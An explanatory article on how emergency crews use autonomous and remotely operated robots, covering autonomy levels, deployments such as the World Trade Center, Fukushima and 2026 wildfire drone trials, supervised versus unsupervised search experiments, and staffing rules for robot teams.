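# Working with autonomous robots in emergency response: trust, handover of control and safety conditions

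## What robots do at emergencies and who works with them

An emergency response robot is a machine that a fire, rescue or disaster crew sends where people cannot go, or where going would put them at serious risk. Some fly, and others drive on tracks or walk on legs. A robot is autonomous to the extent that it works without a person steering it. Few robots at real emergencies are autonomous from start to finish. Journalists call drones autonomous if they fly to a point a firefighter has picked on a map, but also if they find and attack a fire without any human decision. A crew needs to know which kind it has, because the crew's job is different with each.

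### Machines and their jobs

The most familiar robots are small drones with ordinary and thermal cameras. They can inspect a roof before anyone climbs onto it, or detect heat behind smoke. HeliOps' *Firefighting drones move to the next generation* reports that drones in wildland firefighting were first used for live surveillance of fires, then for mapping, and then for detecting hot spots, the patches that may flare up again.

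On the ground, tracked robots carry cameras, gas detectors and radiation meters into collapsed buildings, tunnels and industrial plants. Legged robots, usually four-legged, do similar work and cope better with stairs. Water-cannon robots are heavier and can hold a large nozzle close to a fire, in heat or under a roof that may fall. *Firefighting Robots* (Baker, 2026) lists their uses as spraying water, clearing debris and moving through hazardous environments.

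Aerial wildfire systems are the newest group. Each combines sensors that monitor an area of land with drones that carry water or retardant, a substance that slows burning. The drones carry little, so they need to reach a fire while it is still small.

Mistakes do more harm in some of these jobs than in others. A drone that misses a hot spot does harm mainly when the crew assumes its images show every hot spot. A water-cannon robot can weigh more than a tonne, and it can injure the firefighter beside it if it turns the wrong way in a corridor.

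### The people at the scene

The operator steers or supervises the robot during the mission, usually alongside other tasks. One is telling teammates what the robot's cameras show, which *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes as a very common demand. A person or an automated system must still drive the robot while the operator talks.

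The incident commander is the officer in charge of all people and equipment deployed at the scene. The commander usually doesn't operate the robot but decides whether it goes in and where the crews stand while it works, often based on the operator's spoken report.

Responders are the firefighters, rescuers, medics and others sent to deal with the emergency. Some work within a few metres of the robot. They have no controller, may never have trained with the robot, and have their own tasks to focus on. The people in danger know the least about the robot. Someone trapped under a slab did not choose to be near one and may not understand what it is for.

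Some systems require additional roles. A squadron of firefighting drones needs a technician to refill the tanks and change the batteries, and if helicopters are also flying, someone has to keep them away from the drones.

### Levels of autonomy

Chiou and colleagues describe the level of autonomy as the degree to which a robot takes its own decisions and acts on them. The scale runs from a person controlling everything to the robot controlling everything. A tracked robot entering a smoke-filled building to look for a missing worker shows how the main arrangements differ:

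- Teleoperation: a person steers the robot's every movement from a distance. The operator stands outside with a controller, watches the camera picture and drives down the corridor. If smoke whitens the picture, the operator has to stop or drive blind.
- Directed autonomy: the robot moves and explores by itself while the operator sets goals and priorities. The operator asks for the stairwell first and the offices after it. The robot finds its own way round a fallen shelf.
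- Full autonomy: the robot controls every part of the task. The crew releases it at the door, and its software settles where to search, what counts as a person, and when to come out.
- Variable autonomy: the level can change during the mission. The robot drives itself along the corridor, the operator takes the controls to squeeze it past a half-open door, and then gives the driving back.

Under human-initiative control, only the operator can change the robot's level of autonomy, while under mixed-initiative control the robot's software can change it too. Suppose the operator in the example is steering by hand, tired and distracted by the radio, and the robot has hardly advanced for a minute. Mixed-initiative software that measures progress can switch the robot to driving itself. Chiou and colleagues built switching software that works this way, comparing the robot's performance with an expert's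 standard during the mission.

Some robots correct the operator without changing the level of autonomy. In safeguarded teleoperation, a person steers throughout and the software intervenes only to prevent a collision. Authors also use the terms differently. In an earlier experiment by Chiou's group, the operator used a setting called "autonomy" by clicking on a map, and the robot drove to that point. By the definitions above, this is a simple case of directed autonomy, since a person still chose every destination. In a test report or sales brochure, the decisions the robot makes are therefore a better guide than the label.

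### The World Trade Center and Fukushima

Rescue robots had their first real trial after the attack on the World Trade Center in New York in September 2001. Crews sent them to inspect the spaces beneath the debris and to enter voids that people and search dogs could not get into. The robots often got stuck or broke down. According to Chiou and colleagues' summary of the record, operators also made mistakes in handling them because they were short of sleep, mentally tired and able to see very little in the dust and bad light.

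The second case is more useful for understanding autonomy. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Plant workers with only brief training drove military-grade robots through the buildings to look for damage and measure radiation. They wore protective suits and operated the robots for many hours at a time, sometimes while their dosimeters (which track the wearer's radiation dose) were sounding alarms.

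The robots had various autonomous functions that might have eased some of this, but the people in charge did not use them, and the operators steered by hand throughout. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, because industries in which an error has grave consequences tend to be conservative. It is hard to say from this account whether the decision was a bad one. Nobody had shown that those functions would work in a wrecked reactor building, and a robot stuck in a doorway could have blocked the next one. But the decision meant hours of close manual work by newly trained people under great strain.

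Distrust was one of three reasons Chiou and colleagues gave for why teleoperation still dominated years later. Another was that a partly collapsed building has no regular layout and keeps changing. The third was that crews leave some judgements to people, such as whether a victim is alive or whether a risky move is worth making on incomplete information.

### Machines in use in 2026

Ground robots are still mostly driven remotely. In June 2026, the authorities in Los Angeles used a structural firefighting robot alongside heavy-lift helicopters against repeated flare-ups at a cold-storage building in Boyle Heights, according to ABC7 Los Angeles's *Heavy-lift helicopters, firefighting robot aid battle at cold storage facility* (2026). Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that the city's fire department sees the greatest value of such robots in taking crews out of conditions they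 might not survive while still putting water on the fire. Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026) presents the New York fire department's own robotics programme as a source of lessons for other departments.

In Ukraine, the company Rovertech supplied a first firefighting robot to rescuers in 2025, then designed a successor, the Zmiy Firefighter 2.0, with the State Emergency Service. According to *Ukraine's new 1.3-ton robot firefighter shoots water up to 50 meters* (Zoria, 2026), the new robot can also carry wounded people out of danger. Like the Los Angeles robot, it is appealing because it keeps responders farther from the hazard, which it does just as well when a person drives it the whole way.

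Wildfire drones have moved further from manual control. *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a five-drone system built by Seneca, a San Francisco company. After a camera, lookout sensor or emergency call reveals a fire, firefighters send the drones a GPS position through an app and launch them from a towed platform. The firefighters can mark areas to avoid, but they do not steer the drones. The drones attack the fire one after another and fly back, and one technician can refill each drone and change its battery within minutes. Once crews arrive, they decide whether the drones should make more runs. Under the definitions above, this is directed autonomy, although the press simply calls the drones autonomous.

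Each drone carries about 100 pounds of liquid, or 12 gallons of water, so a wave of five delivers about 60 gallons (230 litres). The drones average around 30 miles an hour and have a round-trip range of up to 10 miles in ordinary use, so they take about ten minutes to reach a fire five miles from the platform. Seneca designed the system to put fires out within 10 to 15 minutes of discovery. At that distance, a launch that waits five minutes for someone's approval may come too late.

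Fire services are still trying the system out. The fire department of Aspen, Colorado, planned to take on five Seneca drones from July 2026 (DroneXL, 2026), and Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, was testing them that same month. DroneXL's *Cal Fire tests Seneca autonomous drones* (2026) describes shared airspace as a harder problem than how much the drones can carry, because crewed firefighting aircraft have to land whenever an unauthorised drone appears. The drones fly only a few dozen feet above the ground, which TechSpot says is low enough to stay clear of air traffic. That may be true on the way to a fire, but helicopters come down low over the fire itself to drop water, so height alone will not separate them from the drones.

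The closest thing to full autonomy in 2026 was a contest run by XPRIZE, a foundation that organises prize competitions. It held the finals of its Autonomous Wildfire Response track near Nenana, Alaska, in June, and Mouallem reported from the site in *How to win an XPRIZE*. Each team's system had to monitor up to 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours. When the organisers lit a fire in that area, the system had ten minutes to find it and put it out without a pilot, and had to leave alone the barbecues and campfires that volunteers lit as decoys.

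XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes the systems of the three competing teams. Dryad Networks, a German company, uses solar-powered sensors spread through the forest to detect the gases of a smouldering fire before flames appear. When a sensor raises an alarm, the system sends one drone with an infrared camera to confirm and locate the fire, then a second to drop water. AURA Foresight, a team from Britain and Australia, uses cameras on raised platforms to look for smoke. Its software estimates where the smoke is rising from, sends a small drone to tell a real fire from a decoy, and then directs a group of larger drones to attack. Anduril, an American defence company, uses a sensor tower and aircraft with heat-sensing cameras. Its software combines their reports and, once it has confirmed a fire, assigns the nearest suppression drone to drop balls of retardant. All three systems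 go from confirming a fire to attacking it without a person's approval.

Mouallem writes that Anduril's system failed to detect either of its first two test fires, and that with less than two hours left, the judges let the company withdraw, demonstrate only its suppression drones, or try again. Anduril chose to try again. EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) reports that all three teams passed the detection stage, so passing evidently did not require finding every fire. Two teams dropped suppressant, but no team put a fire out completely within ten minutes, and the $3.5 million grand prize described in XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* went unclaimed. Anduril took first place and a separate award for detection.

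The conditions were also favourable. XPRIZE had picked a remote, thinly settled area partly to reduce hazards on the ground. Specialists from the University of Alaska Fairbanks managed the airspace, and volunteers stood by to put out any fire the machines missed. The trials therefore tested whether a system could act without an operator, but not whether it could do so above a working fire crew or a neighbourhood being evacuated.

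### Where robots are most useful and least reliable

In all of this work, the conditions that lead a crew to send a robot also make the robot more likely to fail, and better hardware only partly solves this problem. Smoke that keeps firefighters out of a corridor also blinds ordinary cameras. Rubble that people cannot cross also traps a robot's tracks and legs. The concrete and steel that make a collapsed building dangerous to search also block the radio signal between robot and operator.

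Several of these failures occurred during an exercise in Lebanon, Indiana, in August 2003. Researchers working with a federal rescue team, Indiana Task Force 1, placed mannequins in part of an abandoned library and had that part demolished around them. Over 27 hours, they ran four robots for a total of ten hours. Many participants missed mannequins because the spaces were dark and the robots' sensors had a narrow field of view. Operators in protective equipment struggled with the controls and could hardly see their screens. Wireless robots often lost their connection in the rubble, and background noise stopped voice control from working on the robots that used it. Sensors and radios have improved a great deal since 2003, but responders still wear gloves and work in dark, noisy places around concrete.

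A robot that can drive itself need not stop when its radio link drops. Chiou and colleagues list intermittent communications, along with fatigue and heavy workload, among the problems that autonomous functions could relieve. But the operator also needs the link to see what the robot is doing. If it drops inside the smoke-filled building, the robot has to carry on alone, and nobody outside can see whether it has found the missing worker or driven past.

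## Deciding whether to send a robot and what to leave to it

An incident commander with a robot at the scene has to decide, in this order, whether it would help at all, which tasks to give it, and how much of each task to leave to its software. Manufacturers advertise the level of autonomy, so commanders can easily start with the last decision by mistake. But even a robot that explores flawlessly by itself is of little use at a collapse where the crew already knows where everyone is and needs only more people to dig them out.

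### Whether a robot would help

A ground robot can do most for survivors who are deeply trapped, because nobody can see or reach them. Robin Murphy, a rescue robotics researcher who had responded to 30 disasters by the 2021 Surfside building collapse in Florida (Texas A&M, 2021), estimated in slides that they make up 20% of survivors (Murphy, 2010). The other 80% are on the surface or only lightly trapped. Crews take 12 to 18 hours to find the deeply trapped survivors, and a team of ten then needs another 4 to 10 hours to get them out.

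Many crews will not have a ground robot. In *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies*, Murphy said that ground robots cost $50,000 to $150,000, which public safety agencies could not afford, while drones cost as little as $1,000.

If a robot is already on scene, the main drawback of using it is the delay. Someone has to unload it, start it, check the radio link and drive it in, and a victim may be getting weaker meanwhile. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, compares that delay with the danger to a rescuer.

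A crew hears a woman tapping under a partly collapsed building. The only way to her is a crawl space beneath a cracked slab. The commander can send a rescuer in at once or first send a small robot to inspect the slab and the route.

- If the rescuer goes in at once, there is a 2% risk that the rescuer dies.
- The robot needs 20 minutes of preparation and 10 minutes for the inspection, so the woman waits 30 minutes longer.
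- There is an 80% chance that the robot sends back usable pictures. They would let the rescuer avoid the weakest part of the slab, which cuts the risk to 0.5%. Without them it stays at 2%.
- The woman's chance of survival falls by 2 percentage points an hour.

With the robot, the rescuer's risk is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%, which is 1.2 points lower than before. The delay costs the woman 1 point. If the commander gives both lives equal weight, sending the robot first is slightly better. Small changes to the situation can reverse that:

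| Situation (invented numbers) | Extra wait for the woman | Added risk to her | Risk removed from rescuers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 30 min | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | Robot first |
| Preparing the robot takes 30 minutes | 40 min | 1.3 points | 1.2 points | Enter at once |
| She is bleeding and loses 10 points an hour | 30 min | 5.0 points | 1.2 points | Enter at once |
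| She is bleeding, but the crew must spend 25 minutes propping up the entrance anyway | 5 min | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | Robot first |
| Two rescuers have to go in | 30 min | 1.0 points | 2.4 points | Robot first |

Commanders will not know these risks precisely, but the calculation is still useful because it shows that the delay that matters is the time the robot adds to the work the crew has to do anyway. If a crew unloads and starts its robot on arrival, before anyone knows whether they will need it, the robot can be worth sending in cases where it would otherwise come too late.

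In the example, the crew knows that the woman is there and alive. If they only suspected it, the robot would be worth more, because it could find the space empty and spare the rescuer the trip. A commander should also consider the risk, left out of the example, that the robot jams in the crawl space and blocks the only way in. The margin is only 0.2 points, so even a very small chance of this would reverse the answer.

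### Which tasks to give it

The robot has to fit the place. In an interview with Uncrewed Systems, Murphy recalled that the military robots available at the World Trade Center were too big, and that crews used only shoebox-sized or snake-like ones in the rubble pile. At Surfside in 2021, according to Texas A&M, searchers used a drone to inspect the upper floors of the part of the building that was still standing. This job suited a drone very well, because the alternative was to send people up into a damaged tower, and anyone could look at the pictures and judge whether they were good enough.

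The task should also be one that is holding up the rescue. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of robots that searched for victims and led them to an exit while a fire spread. More exploration did not necessarily produce more rescues, because each victim found must also be brought out. The simulation used a grid and made-up victims, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be at a real incident, but the same reasoning applies to a collapse. If a commander's only team of ten will be digging for the next eight hours, finding a second survivor an hour sooner may change nothing, and the robot might do more good watching the slab above the diggers.

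Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. Someone will see that a drone has photographed the wrong wall, but if a robot drives past an unconscious man and its software marks the room as searched, the record looks the same as it would for an empty room. Crews can hand over tasks fairly freely when mistakes are easy to spot. For tasks like the room search, a person has to check the robot's findings, or the crew has to treat "nothing found" as "not yet searched".

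### Sixteen missions with one robot team

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on how much to leave to the robot. It covers 16 search missions, ten hours in all, with real robots and a system built for the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

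In the contest, teams sent robots into tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves that they had never seen. The robots had to find objects such as ropes, drills, backpacks and mannequins standing in for survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres. Each team could submit only a limited number of reports (45 for 40 objects in the final), which discouraged guessing. At the final in Kentucky in September 2021, the team led by Data61, part of the Australian science agency CSIRO, tied for the top score and came second on the tie-break.

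Data61's operators could teleoperate a robot, give it a point to drive to, or leave it to explore. They found directed autonomy the most effective. The robots shared their maps and bid for tasks, so the best-placed robot took each one. The operator could assign a task directly or mark an area on the map as a priority, and the robots then worked out which of them would go and by what route.

Four of the 16 missions were hour-long runs in caves in Queensland, which the team staged itself after the pandemic stopped the contest's cave round. Robinson and colleagues later found from the logs that the team had located 16 of 44 objects and that the operators had steered by hand for less than nine minutes out of four hours. The operators stepped in mostly to send robots into new areas, which led to two more finds. Every run had an operator, so the runs couldn't show how the robots would have done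 alone.

The other 12 missions were an experiment to answer that. Each lasted 30 minutes, and they ran over three days at a test site in Brisbane, on courses with rocks, stairs, dark tunnels, narrow gaps and dead ends. Most runs used three robots, two on tracks and one on four legs, and one pair of runs used four robots. Each course held 16 objects. In six runs, an expert operator could intervene at any time. In the other six, the operator started the robots and then had to leave them alone. The percentages below come from the totals.

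| Result over six runs each | Supervised | Unsupervised | Supervised compared with unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 (94%) | 81 (84%) | 11% more |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² | 11% more |
| Distance driven | 9,455 m | 8,324 m | 14% more |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s | 38 seconds sooner |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 | one fewer |

The operators got these results with very little driving. In supervised runs, the robots spent 70% of the time in directed autonomy, 12% exploring with no input and 1.25% under teleoperation. The remaining 17% or so was emergency stop, which includes the time each robot waited for its first use. Robinson and colleagues also report that operators drove by hand for an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds a run, or about 7% of 30 minutes. The two teleoperation figures don't quite match, but both are small.

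The advantage of having an operator was also uneven. On the first course, one supervised team took 11.5 minutes less than its unsupervised counterpart to find 15 objects. In the last pair of runs, however, the unsupervised robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the supervised ones. The operator made the clearest difference at narrow gaps. In one unsupervised run, a robot squeezed past a chair and then stopped exploring because its software generated no further task on the other side. The operator, who could only watch, said that driving it manually for a short stretch or marking a couple of points on the map would have got it going again.

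Operators also sometimes did harm. One recalled an earlier cave run in which the crew lost confidence in the software, took manual control and rolled the robots over, damaging them. After the unsupervised runs, he advised leaving the robots alone "unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". The operators gave fairly specific reasons for intervening: a robot was heading for ground where it would fall, it had already failed to get through a gap, the robots had overlooked a promising area, or they had too little time left to get there on their own.

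The nine extra objects are only limited evidence of how much an operator adds. Only two operators took part, and each had already done about 100 runs, so a fire service can't assume that its own operators would add as much. The supervised run also always came first, and both runs used the same layout. By the second run, the robots had half an hour more wear, which may have held them back, but the operator had already seen where many of the objects were, which may have helped him confirm what they found.

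An operator still took part in the unsupervised runs. The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so he looked at each detection and decided whether to submit it. He could not correct an object's name or position, even if the picture showed the mistake. Operators could make such corrections in supervised runs, and one said he had scored at least one point that way. Some of the nine objects may therefore be due to a person reading images well rather than to steering.

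A safety observer also walked behind every robot, ready to press the emergency stop. One operator said this let him stop worrying about accidents. No observer can follow a robot into a building that is too dangerous to enter, so an operator in a real emergency would also have to worry about accidents. The experiment recorded two safety events against three, a difference too small to show that supervision makes robots safer.

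### Novices who did better when the robot drove

An older experiment at the Idaho National Laboratory appears to show the opposite. *I call shotgun!* (Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues, 2004) first reported that more than 100 novices did better with the robot "in the driver's seat", and *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) gave the details. The participants were 107 visitors to the laboratory's science fair, aged 3 to 78 and 14 on average. They had never controlled a robot remotely and got no practice. Each had 60 seconds to find five objects, including two mannequins and a mock explosive, in an arena of office dividers that they could see only through the robot's camera.

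Half of the participants drove the robot with a joystick in safeguarded teleoperation. For the other half, the robot drove itself, and moving the joystick briefly overrode it. People who let the robot drive found 22% more objects on average than those who drove (2.87 against 2.35).

Sharing the work among more people did not make joystick driving as fast as letting the robot drive itself. Bruemmer and colleagues tested whether a beginner with a joystick, a camera and one minute simply has too much to do. They put 120 volunteers in teams of six, split the driving, the navigation and the camera between three stations with two people at each, and gave the navigators a map showing where the three mannequins were. The teams whose robot drove itself finished in 467 seconds on average, against 641 for the teams using a joystick.

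These results fit the Australian ones better than they seem to, because in both cases the robot did better when it drove itself and a person set the priorities. Robinson and colleagues found that a directed robot did better than one left alone. Bruemmer and colleagues found that a robot that drove itself, with occasional directions, did better than one that a person drove. The Idaho arenas were small and indoors, however, and a robot that drives well between office dividers may not drive well over rubble. The people working with the robots were also museum and science fair visitors, not firefighters.

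Whether a person's directions help a robot depends on the person's experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The simulation used Data61's software and maps based on the contest. Each person could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered afterwards. The robot covered more ground with help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone. Help from novices did not measurably increase coverage, and some of their interventions made it worse.

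In one tunnel, the robot did better on its own than any of the groups did. It had no real difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The others mostly redirected the robot when they should have left it alone.

The novices were also about as confident in their interventions as the experts, averaging 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8, so asking who feels ready won't tell a commander who should be allowed to overrule the robot. The study included only five experienced people, and its analysis appears to treat each participant's four runs as independent, which would make the differences seem more certain than they are. But its findings are consistent with the Idaho result, and they suggest that a crew whose trained operator is absent should let the robot drive and step in only if it is plainly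 stuck or in danger.

### Murphy's law of autonomy

All of these experiments used robots that worked roughly as intended, but real deployments often go worse. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, saw a pattern in Murphy's case studies of robots in the field and named it "Murphy's law of autonomy" after her. Under this law, a robot system will fall short of its planned level of autonomy, which will create or worsen a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people who have to solve the problem.

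Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) argue in *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* that machines follow their instructions literally and fail when a situation doesn't match them. Machines are also much worse than people at noticing when a colleague is in trouble and adjusting, so people do most of the work of coordinating. Developers tend to underestimate how much of this work there will be. Suppose a fire service buys a robot that can search a building alone, and so sends only one operator, who also has to handle the radio. The robot gets stuck every few minutes. The operator has to drive it without a good view, because nobody thought driving would be necessary, and stops answering the radio.

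The evidence supports the claim that autonomy falls short fairly well. Data61's robots were among the best in the world at this task and ran on courses at their own developers' test site. Without supervision, they missed 15 of 96 objects and needed a person to sort out their false alarms. At the 2026 wildfire contest in Alaska, no system put its fire out completely within the ten minutes allowed. The last pair of Robinson and colleagues' runs is an exception, since the unsupervised robots found everything, but the layout suited them and radio relays were already in place.

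The claim about coordination is less certain, because it depends on what the designers did beforehand. An early version of the Idaho robot freed itself automatically whenever it got stuck. Bruemmer and colleagues found that this confused people and could lead to a fight for control between person and robot, much as the law predicts, so they changed the software to make the robot ask for permission first. Data61 spent three years improving its operators' screens and ways of directing the robots, which gave them the means to coordinate. The operators could fix most problems in seconds, but coordination still took effort, and they reported a higher workload than when they only watched.

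Recent research has not settled whether more autonomy saves people work. In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis (2025) state that autonomous systems routinely fail to deliver their promised benefits in the field, and that more autonomy often adds supervision and coordination work instead of removing it. They base this on earlier studies and do not test it again. Their method for designers is a sensible response to the problem. It maps who depends on whom for what during a mission, and counts keeping each other informed as work in its own right. They demonstrate it on a disaster-robot example.

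The law that robots fall short of their intended autonomy is rather easy to satisfy, since any system falls short if its makers set the target high enough. It is more useful as a planning rule. If a robot is supposed to do a task by itself, the crew should have someone ready to direct it, and if it is supposed to need only directions, someone should be ready to drive it.

### Writing the plan down

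A concept of operations is a plan, made before the mission, for who does what, at which level of autonomy, and when that changes. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose setting the level of autonomy for each task by how far the team trusts the robot to do it and how much is at stake morally. In their examples, a slow rover that the team trusts may map an empty building with full autonomy, but an unreliable drone flying near civilians has to drop to a lower level, either because a person intervenes or because the software hands back control.

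Many tasks lie between these extremes. Even a crew that trusts its robot completely may face a decision that should not be left to software, such as whether to break off a search to help someone who is trying to get out. Webb and Hunt argue that in some of these situations no robot could earn enough trust to act alone, so a person has to take over or supervise more closely. They do not discuss unproven robots on harmless tasks, but it seems reasonable to allow these robots a good deal of autonomy, since the worst outcome is some lost time or a lost robot, and the crew learns what the robot can do.

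Their plan would also set out what the robots report, when they must signal uncertainty, which actions are off limits, and who is morally and legally responsible, from the operator up to the commander and the manufacturer. If the software is to change the level by itself, the plan needs a trigger that software can measure, such as "no progress for one minute", rather than something as vague as "when the robot is struggling".

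All of this is a proposal, and Webb and Hunt do not report a trial in which crews with such a plan did better than crews without one. Trust is also a risky basis for a plan, because people can trust a robot for bad reasons. Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires or by counting how often people step in, but the robot's record at the task in similar conditions is a safer guide for planning.

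The table below fills in such a plan for the collapse in the earlier example. The crew, the robots and the thresholds are invented.

| Task | Trust in the robot for this task | Moral stakes | Level of autonomy | What changes the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the walls that are still standing (drone) | High: many similar flights, and the crew can check every picture | Low while nobody is underneath | Directed autonomy: the operator picks the walls, the drone flies the route | Someone walks underneath: the operator takes over and flies it clear |
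| Map the evacuated basement car park (tracked robot) | High: flat floor and low speed | Low: the crew has confirmed that it is empty | Full autonomy | The robot detects a possible person: it stops and alerts the operator |
| Search gaps in the rubble for survivors (small tracked robot) | Medium: it moves well but has missed people covered in dust | High: someone it misses may die | Directed autonomy for movement; a person checks every detection | No progress for one minute: the operator drives |
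| Take a radio and water to the trapped woman (small tracked robot) | Low: few trials this close to a person | High: it could hurt her or bring down debris | Teleoperation, while a medic talks to her | The camera picture freezes: the robot stops until the picture returns |
| Lift the rubble off her | None: nobody has tested the robot at this | Very high | No robot: rescuers and a medic do it | Nothing during this mission |

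The same small robot appears in two rows at different levels, and even the search for survivors is split between robot and commander. The robot chooses its own path through the rubble, but the commander decides whether a gap is empty, because wrongly declaring it empty would end the search for anyone still inside. Such splits support Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods, who in 2013 listed "clearly separated" levels of autonomy as one of the field's myths. The University of Colorado's *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* reproduces their list.

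The task in the last row stays with people for both technical and medical reasons. A robot strong enough to lift the slab would not remove the medical risk. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems that freeing a survivor takes ten hours on average, and that suddenly taking the weight off can cause fatal shock and kidney failure unless the person gets the right drugs at the right time.

A crew can also use the table to check whether it has enough people. Under Murphy's law, any row may drop a level without warning, so three of the rows could require someone to drive or fly by hand at the same moment. One of Robinson and colleagues' operators said that once he picked up the joystick he could do nothing else, so he could not have driven one robot through a door and another up a hill at the same time. A crew with one operator should therefore not run the drone flight and the rubble search together, even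 though both need very little attention when they go well.

Writing such a plan takes time that a crew may not have, particularly if the robot arrives with an unfamiliar team from another service. Webb and Hunt suggest that emergency services could agree on a standard approach in advance. A service could keep a table like this for each common type of incident. The commander would only have to change the rows that don't fit, such as one that assumes the car park is empty.

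## Keeping the crew aware of what is happening

A plan can require the operator to take the controls when the robot has made no progress for a minute, but somebody has to notice that the minute has passed. The operator may miss it while reading out gas levels over the radio. The incident commander often depends on the operator's radio reports and so knows even less about the robot.

### Three levels of situation awareness

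*Search and Rescue Robotics*, by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, uses Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness. Endsley, who studies how people work with complex systems, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next.

Suppose a robot is searching a smoky office. On the screen, the operator perceives a dark shape beside a desk. Understanding means recognising the shape as a boot, concluding that somebody is lying behind the desk, and knowing that this is the second room on the left. Foreseeing means working out that smoke will fill the main stairs before a crew can climb them, so the crew should take the back stairs.

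A firefighter in the room could turn around, feel the heat and listen for breathing, but the robot's operator has a narrow view from a camera near the floor. Any of the three levels of awareness (perceiving, understanding and foreseeing) can fail. At the World Trade Center, one robot sent back only black pictures for 1 minute 40 seconds of a seven-minute run before its radio link failed, so its operator perceived nothing. Failures of understanding are harder to spot, because the picture may be clear even when the operator is wrong about which room it shows. Foreseeing what will happen next often depends on things outside the picture, such as the battery charge or a fire on the floor below.

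Operators spend much of a mission building this awareness. Murphy and colleagues report that ground robots inside collapsed buildings were moving only 51% of the time, and that only 44% of their operators' activities directly involved navigation. A robot that drove itself perfectly would therefore have taken over less than half of those operators' activities.

### How many people a robot needs

Robot designers have long hoped that one person could run many robots. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke objected in 2010 that researchers often ignored safety and took it for granted that fewer people per robot was better, as *Gnirut* (2018) recounts. Their own rule counts the jobs instead. It requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (the camera or other instrument that the mission depends on), and one more for safety:

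people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A drone with one camera therefore needs three people, and two such drones need five. The rule fits what Murphy's team found three months after Hurricane Katrina, when it flew a small helicopter drone close to damaged buildings for eight days. The team needed a pilot, a specialist to run the camera, and a flight director who acted as safety officer and kept track of the whole scene.

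The rule assumes that people are viewing the scene through the robot as it works, that each vehicle and each payload needs someone's full attention, and that one safety officer can watch over everything. The rule is a starting point, and a service can merge two roles if it shows that one person can see everything both roles require. If a drone maps a field by itself and nobody needs the pictures until it lands, the crew can probably do without the camera specialist, but somebody must still supervise the flight. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy points out that even fully autonomous mapping flights have a person on call in case of trouble.

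Ground robot crews also benefit from a second person. Murphy cites experiments in which two responders sharing one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone. Operators steered those early robots by hand, so a second person might help less when the robot drives itself. Goodrich and Schultz's online survey of human-robot interaction, *Live Document*, found strong support for using at least two operators in field trials of mature rescue robots, but only partial support in competitions with newer and more ambitious ones.

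### Fan-out and the time that alerts take

Designers who want one person to run several robots often start from "fan-out", the number of robots a person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as one way to measure how much attention a robot demands. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) gives the formula:

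fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 4 ÷ 1 + 1 = 5. One operator can handle five robots by spending a minute on each in turn, returning to the first just as it needs help again.

This schedule leaves no time for anything else, and it works only if the robots are identical, have similar tasks, do not depend on one another and need help at regular intervals. Real robots can get stuck at the same time. *Live Document* therefore treats fan-out as an upper limit and a guideline for designers, which makes fan-out a poor basis for staffing a mission.

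The operator must also answer the robots' alerts. Suppose there are only three robots, but each sends two alerts a minute, and the operator needs 10 seconds to look at each one. Checking alerts then takes 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 seconds of every minute, which leaves no time for steering. The table adds alerts to the same invented example, in which steering each robot takes one minute in five.

| Alerts from each robot | Operator's time for steering it | Operator's time for its alerts | Total | Robots one operator can manage |
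|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 20% | 5 |
| One every two minutes | 20% | 8% | 28% | 3 |
| One a minute | 20% | 17% | 37% | 2 |
| Two a minute | 20% | 33% | 53% | 1 |

Even these figures are generous, because they leave out the radio and the time an operator needs to work out what a robot has been doing. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz included the time needed to regain awareness when she analysed semi-autonomous vehicles in arid and wooded terrain, and concluded that one operator could control two of them.

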